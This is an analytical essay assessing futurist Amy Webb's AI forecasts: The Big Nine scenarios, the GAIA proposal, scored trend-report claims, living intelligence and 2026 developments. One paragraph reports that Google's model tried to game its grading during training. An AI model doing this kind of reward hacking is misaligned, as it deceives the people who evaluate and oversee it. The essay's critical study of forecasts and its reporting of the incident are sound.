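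VentureBeat, which does not separate the two bad futures, says that Amazon never has another AI device as successful as its Echo speaker and joins forces with Apple in the 2020s as "Applezon". Principus places this in the pragmatic scenario and describes an exclusive partnership, not a merger. Morris's list of headings supports that reading, because the pragmatic chapter's section on 2049 is called "And Then There Were Five", and the six companies without Facebook make five only if Apple and Amazon are still separate. Morris also lists a passage on Amazon and Apple under the catastrophic scenario, but that is probably the one about Amazon families and Apple families.

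By December 2026 Apple and Amazon had neither merged nor built a joint operating system. They have until the end of the decade, but either looks very unlikely because Apple is now building its AI models on Google's. In Webb's story, Apple and Google lead the two rival camps.

In Webb's catastrophic scenario, chief AI officers run large corporations. The job title is now common, and in March 2024 the White House told federal agencies to appoint one each within 60 days. Predicting the job title was not much of a forecast, because Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, had already published advice on hiring a chief AI officer in 2016. Unlike the officers in the scenario, real ones don't run their companies, and the federal ones are there partly to manage the risks that everyone in the scenario ignores.

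Webb's forecasts for particular companies have done badly so far. In the catastrophic scenario, Facebook is following MySpace into decline by 2029 and Microsoft is a minor player in AI. In 2026, Meta's apps still have more than three billion daily users, and Microsoft is still one of AI's main backers and suppliers. The same scenario has IBM fading, which has happened. But the optimistic scenario has IBM reviving Socrates as an AI descended from its Watson system, and the pragmatic one has Watson working with Google on health. IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell most of its Watson Health business.

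Webb's "paper cuts" have held up better. Google (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in rare cases during training, its model tried to game its grading. This is known as reward hacking, and one of Webb's nine companies was reporting it seven years after her book. Researchers had already documented the problem when she wrote, so she deserves credit for taking it seriously but not for discovering it.

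Much of the rest of Webb's forecast is for dates that have not yet arrived. She predicts that smartphones will give way to wearable devices by about 2029, though people still buy more than a billion phones a year. She places the "five" companies in 2049, and the digital occupation, the extermination and the limit on self-improvement in 2069. The world's population may well have passed ten billion by then, since the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

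### What GAIA would do

Webb's main proposal is to found GAIA now. According to TechTalks, its members would be AI researchers, sociologists, economists, game theorists, political scientists and futurists from every member country. She told Voices in AI's *Episode 94* that it would work much like the International Atomic Energy Agency, setting and enforcing global standards. It would audit companies, try to break into their systems, and clean up biased training data. In Silicon Republic's *Futurist Amy Webb envisions how AI technology could go off the rails* (2019), she said it would also test advanced systems before their release and watch for progress towards superintelligence.

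Members would also adopt fifteen principles. Companies would have to put safety above speed, and any system that caused harm would have to be able to report what went wrong. PDRs would be opt-in, and no single party would completely control the records. Under one principle, terms of service would have to be simple enough for a third grader to understand, a real improvement that would not require an international alliance.

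The atomic agency is hard to imitate. Its inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium because these are scarce physical materials that need large plants to process, but anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it in minutes. Inspectors could more easily track the chips that train the largest models, since few companies make them and they fill very large buildings, but Webb's list of tasks focuses on standards, data and testing.

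China would be invited to join the alliance, though Webb thought it unlikely to accept. Her slides for American defence officials, NSI's *DoD Strategic Multilayer Assessment* (2019), list economic sanctions as the alliance's "drivers". In the optimistic scenario, according to ProSPER, American universities might ban Chinese students to put pressure on Beijing. Yet also in 2019, she complained to HuffPost that the United States was antagonising China and making no effort to improve relations. A government can combine threats with an invitation, but Webb barely explains why Beijing would respond by joining.

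A partial test began in October 2022, when the United States started restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to get computing power, but Beijing has not given up surveillance in return for better chips. Instead, it has invested in making its own chips, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and invited all other countries to join.

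ProSPER's members objected that the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan lead the alliance in Webb's good future, with no country from the global South among the leaders. They thought this undermined her earlier argument for diversity. It also makes the plan less likely to work, because Webb worries that China will win over poorer countries with loans and technology, and the alliance could offer those countries a leading role in GAIA.

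### Public money and clean data

Webb also wants the government to pay for basic AI research, so that companies can test their systems without promising investors a product. Principus reports her claim that the six American companies' research spending in 2017 was about five times the government's total science and technology research budget. It gives the companies' figure as $63 million, clearly an error for $63 billion. Even with that corrected, the comparison is misleading, because the federal government spent well over $100 billion on research and development that year, though little of it on AI.

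Her point about AI in particular is sound, but the sums are now daunting. Mal Warwick reads her as calling for tens of billions of dollars, which is what Alphabet alone now spends on research and development in a year. That much money would transform university laboratories and pay for a lot of safety research that no investor wants, but it wouldn't free the companies from their investors.

Webb suggested to Rotman that researchers use AI to find bias in AI training data. IBM's laboratory in India had analysed books shortlisted for the Man Booker Prize between 1969 and 2017 and found that male characters were more likely to have high-level jobs. Researchers could use the same techniques to search popular training sets, and the companies could share the cost of new ones. Correcting the bias is harder than finding it, because someone would have to decide what a corrected collection of novels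 should look like.

Webb wants ordinary people to read terms of service and check their privacy settings. Science News found this call to action "somewhat perfunctory". ProSPER objected to her request that readers stop pressing the companies for quarterly profits, because that pressure comes from large investors and hedge funds.

### Incentives in place of regulation

Webb opposes the two usual remedies for powerful companies, breaking them up and regulating them. She told Axios that breaking them up was "totally impractical", and she warned in her slides for the defence officials that it could cause security problems later. She said regulation was too slow for a field that changes every week, and she asked HuffPost how Google was supposed to operate under a dozen different sets of rules. She proposed economic incentives instead, which would let companies keep making money while rewarding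 long-term planning and openness about data.

Webb was right that regulation is slow. When ChatGPT came out, more than a year and a half after the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, legislators were still negotiating the law and had to add rules for general-purpose models. But an alliance of many governments would probably take at least as long to agree. The complaint about a dozen rulebooks is an argument for a single rulebook, which would still be regulation.

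GAIA itself would be a regulator. It would set and enforce standards, audit companies and test products before release, as a drug agency does, but across borders. ProSPER noticed a related contradiction in Webb's comparison of AI to public goods such as roads and clean air, both of which governments regulate. The air in American cities got cleaner because Congress regulated car makers through the Clean Air Act rather than just nudging them.

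The incentives also depend on the threat of regulation, which Webb wants to avoid. She conceded to HuffPost that the companies had shown they would not police themselves, so she was relying on their fear of being regulated. That is a reasonable way to bargain, but it works only if the companies believe regulation is coming, and a government that took her advice and ruled it out would have little leverage left.

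ProSPER complains that the Big Nine still hold everyone's information in Webb's optimistic future. Her best answer is that individuals own their records. But according to ProSPER, she expects people to withdraw access only rarely, because they have learned to trust the companies, and a right that hardly anyone uses puts little pressure on a company. The right would do more if another firm could take over a person's record within a day, so requiring systems to work together matters more than legal ownership. The companies have good commercial reasons to resist that requirement, and a regulator would probably have to impose it.

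### What exists in 2026

No single body does the job Webb proposed for GAIA. Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. It later merged with the OECD's work on AI, and it produces research and advice. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, but the panel cannot inspect laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some advanced models before release, which is close to what Webb had in mind, but it relies on the developers' agreement.

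The European Union comes closest to GAIA on enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). These are the powers Webb proposed for GAIA, limited to one market, and they came from the kind of law she thought wouldn't work. After four months, it is still unclear how effective they are.

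*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Webb's optimistic scenario ends with similar limits in 2069, but it also includes the alliance, which the draft does not. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies could still face the many separate sets of rules that Webb complained about in 2019.

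## Trend reports, conference talks and living intelligence

Most of the deadlines in *The Big Nine* are still years away, but Webb's firm also made much shorter-term forecasts. It published a Tech Trends Report every year from 2008 to 2025. Webb presented the later editions at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival held each March in Austin, Texas.

### How the report worked

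The Future Today Institute's *2018 Tech Trends Report* divided a full entry into six parts: a short explanation of the trend, examples, what to expect in the coming year, a watchlist of the organisations involved, the number of years the firm had followed the trend, and an "action meter". The meter was a small chart that plotted how certain the trend was against how soon it would matter. The trend's position on the chart indicated whether the reader should act now, use it in planning, keep watching or come back later.

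The 2018 entry on "faceprints" is typical. It explained that computers could identify people by their facial features, as Apple's new Face ID did, and said the Japanese company NEC would probably check the faces of everyone taking part in the 2020 Olympics. NEC did supply the system for athletes, staff and journalists, a year late because the pandemic delayed the Games.

The firm used the number of years a trend had been on its list as evidence that the trend was not a fad. But a trend can stay on a list for ten years because it is spreading or because it keeps failing to happen, so the number is weak evidence of accuracy. The contents pages of the 2018 and 2019 reports list no review of earlier forecasts.

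The report kept growing. The 2018 edition had 225 trends in about 250 pages, and roughly 70 of them concerned AI, according to VentureBeat's *China will become the world's unchallenged AI hegemon, says tech trends report* (2018). The Future Today Institute's *2019 Tech Trends Report* (2019) had 315 trends, 48 scenarios and 380 pages. The firm called this a 30 per cent increase in trends, but it was 40 per cent. By 2021 the report had more than 500 trends in twelve separate volumes, according to NISO's *2021 Tech Trends Report Released From Future Today Institute* (2021). The 18th and last edition, in 2025, had 1,000 pages.

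The firm struggled to keep so much text up to date. The 2019 edition still told readers to expect digital assistants everywhere "in 2018", and its entry on photography contained a misplaced sentence about a device that detects emotions from radio waves. These are small slips, but a company following the action meter would want to know that somebody had reconsidered each entry that year.

### Ten claims, scored

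Webb's reports and talks contained many firm predictions with dates, though she would probably object to scoring the reports. "Predictions are brittle," she told CoinDesk in 2020, adding that a good futurist aims at preparation.

The table covers ten claims about AI or the devices it runs, taken from the 2018 and 2019 editions and from Webb's SXSW talk of March 2018, which Lorek (2018) reported. Eight have deadlines. The last two don't, but are among the firm's best early calls. Ten hand-picked claims from two years cannot give a success rate for eighteen editions. Leaving out most of the undated claims probably makes the firm look worse, since vague claims are easier to get right. The sample also can't show whether readers made better decisions.

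| Claim | Source | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the first personal robots will come to market" | VentureBeat | 2018 | Half right: some went on sale, but they were not the first |
| "40% of US households will own a smart speaker" | Future Today Institute, 2019 | 2019 | Wrong: about a quarter to a third of adults did |
| Written summaries of data will be "a standard" feature of most business analytics software | Future Today Institute, 2019 | 2019 | Too early by a year or more |
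| "people will use voice for half of all searches" | Future Today Institute, 2019 | 2020 | Wrong |
| "About half of the interactions you have with computers" will be by voice | Future Today Institute, 2019 | End of 2020 | Wrong |
| Half of people in developed nations "will interact with machines using their voices" | Lorek | 2021 | Right for Americans, but nearly true already |
| "the beginning of the end of traditional smartphones", with a move to wearables starting | Future Today Institute, 2018 | 2028 | Open, but looks wrong |
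| "Passwords will go away", and so will fingerprint scans | Lorek | 2028 | Open, but looks wrong |
| Computers will "spoof our voices" | Future Today Institute, 2018 | None | Right |
| Computers "will soon start" to write software themselves | Future Today Institute, 2018 | None | Right |

The firm's forecasts about voice were its least accurate. Its claim about searches probably goes back to Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who said in 2014 that within five years at least half of searches would use speech or images. Marketers repeated the figure for years and usually left out the part about images. Google said in 2016 that a fifth of searches in its app on American Android phones were spoken, so reaching half of all searches by 2020 would have required a very large change in habits. People continued to type their searches, though no company publishes the exact share that are spoken.

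The firm also told publishers and advertisers that they would soon be optimising content for voice search and that the first to move were "likely to reap huge windfalls". Those windfalls didn't come. People mostly used their speakers for music, timers and the weather. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which includes the Alexa speakers, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

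The one forecast about voice that came true was easy to meet. The Pew Research Center had found in 2017 that 46 per cent of American adults already used voice assistants, and a survey by NPR and Edison Research put the figure at 62 per cent in 2022. Webb was also partly right about smartphones, because annual sales had peaked by the time she spoke and have not recovered since. But she wrongly expected something else to replace them. Ray-Ban Meta glasses, the best-selling smart glasses, sold about two million pairs from late 2023 to early 2025, a tiny fraction of phone sales.

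The firm most deserves its reputation for its forecasts about synthetic media. The 2018 edition raised the prospect of audio fraud, and the 2019 edition had a separate entry on synthetic voices, which warned that they could trick consumers. In March 2019, criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice on the phone and got a British subsidiary to send them €220,000. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

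The technology was already public when the firm wrote about it. The firm's examples included a fake video of Barack Obama made at the University of Washington in 2017 and a voice-copying demonstration by the start-up Lyrebird. Webb saw that executives should care about what researchers had just shown, which is useful but easier than predicting a technology before it exists.

### Generative AI and the supercycle

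Webb gave her 2023 SXSW talk less than four months after ChatGPT came out. According to a CNN report that month, she described two directions AI could take over the next ten years. In the good one, developers are open about how their systems work and people choose whether to let AI learn from their data. In the bad one, people lose privacy, a few companies gain power, and AI tries to predict what people want but often gets it wrong. This time she did give a probability, putting the chance of the good one at 20 per cent.

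Webb gives a probability and a ten-year limit here, which is more than she usually offers. It will still be hard to decide in 2033 which future has happened, because each one combines several developments that could go different ways. For example, developers might become more open but still take data without asking.

In 2024 Webb announced a "technology supercycle". Economists use "supercycle" for a long period of high commodity prices, such as the one driven by China's industrial growth in the 2000s. Webb applied the term to AI, biotechnology and networks of connected sensors, which she expected to drive growth together. Silicon Hills News, reporting on her 2025 talk, defined the supercycle as decades of economic expansion followed by a correction or realignment. The forecast has no start date, growth rate or date for the correction, so almost any economic history of the next thirty years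 would fit it.

According to MacroBusiness, Webb told a Deutsche Bank webinar in November 2026 that AI was at the beginning of a shift that could take decades. She pointed out that earlier enthusiasm, in the 1950s and 1980s, had ended in disappointment while the technology kept developing.

### What living intelligence is

Webb grouped the three technologies of the supercycle under the term "living intelligence" in her 2025 talk, which launched the last trends report. She defined it as a system that can "sense and learn and adapt and evolve". On Masters of Scale's *The deep AI shifts that will reshape our lives* (2026), she said she had made up the term and compared the process to a flywheel. Sensors collect data from a body or its surroundings, AI learns from the data and selects an action, and bioengineering lets the system act on living matter. The sensors then detect the effects, and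 the loop starts again.

Diabetes treatment has come partway to living intelligence. Some insulin pumps already read a glucose sensor, calculate and deliver a dose, then adjust based on new readings. The pump is an ordinary machine with a cartridge of insulin. A system that controlled engineered cells making insulin inside the body would be closer to Webb's idea.

Her most striking example in 2025 was the first commercial computer with living human neurons, which she called one of "the first living machines". This was presumably the CL1, which the Australian company Cortical Labs had launched a few days earlier. The company's best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues described in *Neuron* in 2022. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse brain cells on a grid of electrodes and connected the grid to the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to show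 where the ball was, and software turned activity in other areas into paddle movements. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed.

The rallies got longer within about five minutes of play. The team proposed that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their surroundings more predictable, so the noise worked as a kind of penalty. The cells were still poor players, and when the team called them sentient in the paper, a group of other scientists published an objection in the same journal.

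DishBrain put living tissue in an electronic loop, but it only partly fits Webb's definition of living intelligence. The neurons did the learning, whereas in her account AI does, and nothing in the dish evolved. Webb also asked the audience "whose brain parts are in these computers?" The answer is less alarming than the question suggests, because Cortical Labs grows the neurons from stem cells made from adult donors' blood or skin cells. It is still fair to ask what the donors agreed to.

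Another of her examples involves no bioengineering. She told Masters of Scale that Walmart had built, but never used, a shopping cart that took readings from customers' bodies through the handle and called an employee if a customer seemed stressed. Walmart did apply for a patent on such a handle, with sensors for heart rate, temperature and grip, and the application was published in 2018. If the cart counts as living intelligence, so does a fitness watch, and the term adds little to "sensors plus AI".

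Webb also overstated some of the computer science in her 2025 talk. According to Silicon Hills News, she said that AI systems were adopting non-human languages, such as Microsoft's "Droid speak", which let them communicate three times faster. DroidSpeak is a technique in which one language model reuses some of the calculations a closely related model has already done on the same text. It saves time, but engineers designed it, and the models did not develop a language.

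### The Genesis Machine

The biological part of living intelligence comes from *The Genesis Machine* (2022), which Webb wrote with the geneticist Andrew Hessel. The book is about synthetic biology, in which scientists design DNA and put it into cells to give them new abilities. Webb and Hessel compare this to programming. AI helps because there are too many possible designs to test them all. Scientists use a model to pick promising designs, make and test them in a laboratory, and use the results to improve the next round. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurement.

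Webb had been moving towards the subject for some time. Her firm called the 2020s the "synthetic decade" and forecast that custom molecules grown in cells would transform vaccine production, according to VentureBeat's *Quantum computing, AI, China, and synthetics highlighted in 2020 Tech Trends Report* (2020). Vaccine production did change by the end of that year, but the makers of the new mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 produced the RNA with enzymes rather than in living cells.

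Webb and Hessel's book has five scenarios, which are more domestic than those in *The Big Nine*. In one, parents use a company called Wellspring to create their child. Another is set after people have stopped ageing, and a third is a restaurant guide for 2037. A chapter on risks lists nine, the first being that the same research can be used for medicine or weapons. Webb and Hessel also worry about genetic privacy and a divide between families who can pay for genetic improvements and those who can't.

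In her 2025 talk Webb said that "anybody can get biology predictions in minutes". That was largely true at the time, since AlphaFold's predictions were free online, and AI has since become much better at designing new proteins. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets, which usually requires specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, UA.News, November 2026). That is a good rate, but somebody still had to make and test the other 89 per cent, which takes longer than a prediction, and a protein that binds needs much more work before it can become a medicine.

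The same gap between a design and a working product matters for weapons. On Masters of Scale in March 2026, Webb warned that programmable biology would let people who previously lacked the tools make "absolutely terrifying, lethal bioweapons." The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A capable AI might have caught that mistake, so Webb's warning is reasonable, but it would have been less help with growing the bacteria and spreading them.

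### The funeral and the Convergence Outlook

Webb ended the trends report at SXSW in March 2026 with a mock funeral that included a Grim Reaper's cloak. She told Masters of Scale that the world now changed so fast that a static report was out of date by the time it was published, and that trends alone had never been enough. She had known when the 1,000-page edition came out that it would be the last. She borrowed the idea of "creative destruction" from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who used it to describe how new businesses and technologies destroy old ones.

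Webb's firm, the Future Today Strategy Group, still tracks more than a thousand trends, but it now publishes an analysis of how they combine. *Convergence Outlook* defines a convergence as several interacting trends, forces and uncertainties whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and often different in kind. Convergences are supposed to shift power and value, cross industry boundaries and be hard to reverse.

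The idea is sensible, though not new for the firm. In 2018 it told readers that a "critical mass" of technologies would converge that year and that they should look for connections between trends. The new format can still go out of date, because the Outlook, too, is a downloadable document.

It is also hard to tell a convergence from a successful trend. Webb's first example of a convergence for Masters of Scale was the "post-search internet", in which people ask an AI what they would once have searched for on Google. Her evidence was her father-in-law, who is in his eighties, owns a Google phone and asks ChatGPT everything. The change is real, but her firm had forecast it as a single trend eight years earlier. Trend number 18 in the 2018 report was software that reads documents and gives "a precise answer" in place of a list of links.

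The Outlook also says that many convergences are now happening at once, in a "convergence cycle" like the industrial revolution or the spread of the internet in the late 1990s. It lists seven conditions that make such a cycle possible, one of which is that power systems can support rapid growth "without immediate constraint". But one of its convergences is "compute shock", in which demand for AI outgrows the infrastructure, and Webb told Masters of Scale that power was "a binding constraint". So at least one of the firm's own conditions was not met in 2026.

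Of the seven shifts that the firm says are already changing the world, two explicitly involve AI: the economy is "detaching from employment" as robots and AI agents do more of the work, and people are "outsourcing empathy" to chatbots. Three more depend heavily on AI: cameras and sensors that identify people by default, systems that act on predictions before anyone asks, and a cloud that is splitting into regions according to power, water and politics. The other two, surveillance that customers pay for and the physical enhancement of ordinary people, rely on it less.

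The claim about employment is stronger than the evidence supports. Lichtenberg reported an Oxford Economics finding that employers blamed AI for only 4.5 per cent of American job losses. Layoff figures leave out jobs that companies never advertise, so the true effect could be larger, but AI ought to account for a larger share of job losses if the economy were detaching from employment.

Webb told Masters of Scale that between 30 and 50 per cent of Americans had used ChatGPT for mental health, and that this made a language model the country's largest provider of mental healthcare. The higher figure seems to come from a 2025 Sentio University survey, in which 49 per cent of respondents had used a chatbot for support. All the respondents already used chatbots and reported a mental health condition, so the figure doesn't apply to Americans in general. Her underlying worry, that people are relying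 on a product nobody designed for therapy, is still valid without the exaggerated figure.

### Pilots without a plan

In the second half of 2026 Webb turned to how companies were using AI. In October she said that "enormous amounts of capital" were going into pilots "with no strategy ahead of them", as Lichtenberg reported in *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'* (2026). Executives told her they were stuck in "pilot purgatory", running one trial after another without putting any into regular use. She told Lichtenberg about a client that had run 14 or 15 pilots since January, none of which had scaled. Teams often left out the legal and IT departments, she said, so each new pilot started from nothing.

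Lichtenberg cites a Bain & Company survey of 951 companies alongside her complaint. Among those that measured their savings from AI, nearly 40 per cent had saved less than 10 per cent, after aiming for 11 to 20 per cent. Yet 90 per cent of the companies surveyed were increasing their AI budgets, which fits her account of spending that continues regardless of results. But some 60 per cent of the companies that measured their savings had saved 10 per cent or more. The survey also doesn't show that the lack of a strategy caused the shortfall, since the targets may have been too high.

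Webb talks to 100 to 150 chief executives a year, so she is well placed to notice a common problem. But she also sells strategy to them, and companies happy with their plans have less reason to call her. A better test would compare companies that wrote a strategy before their first pilot with similar companies that didn't, and see whose pilots lasted.
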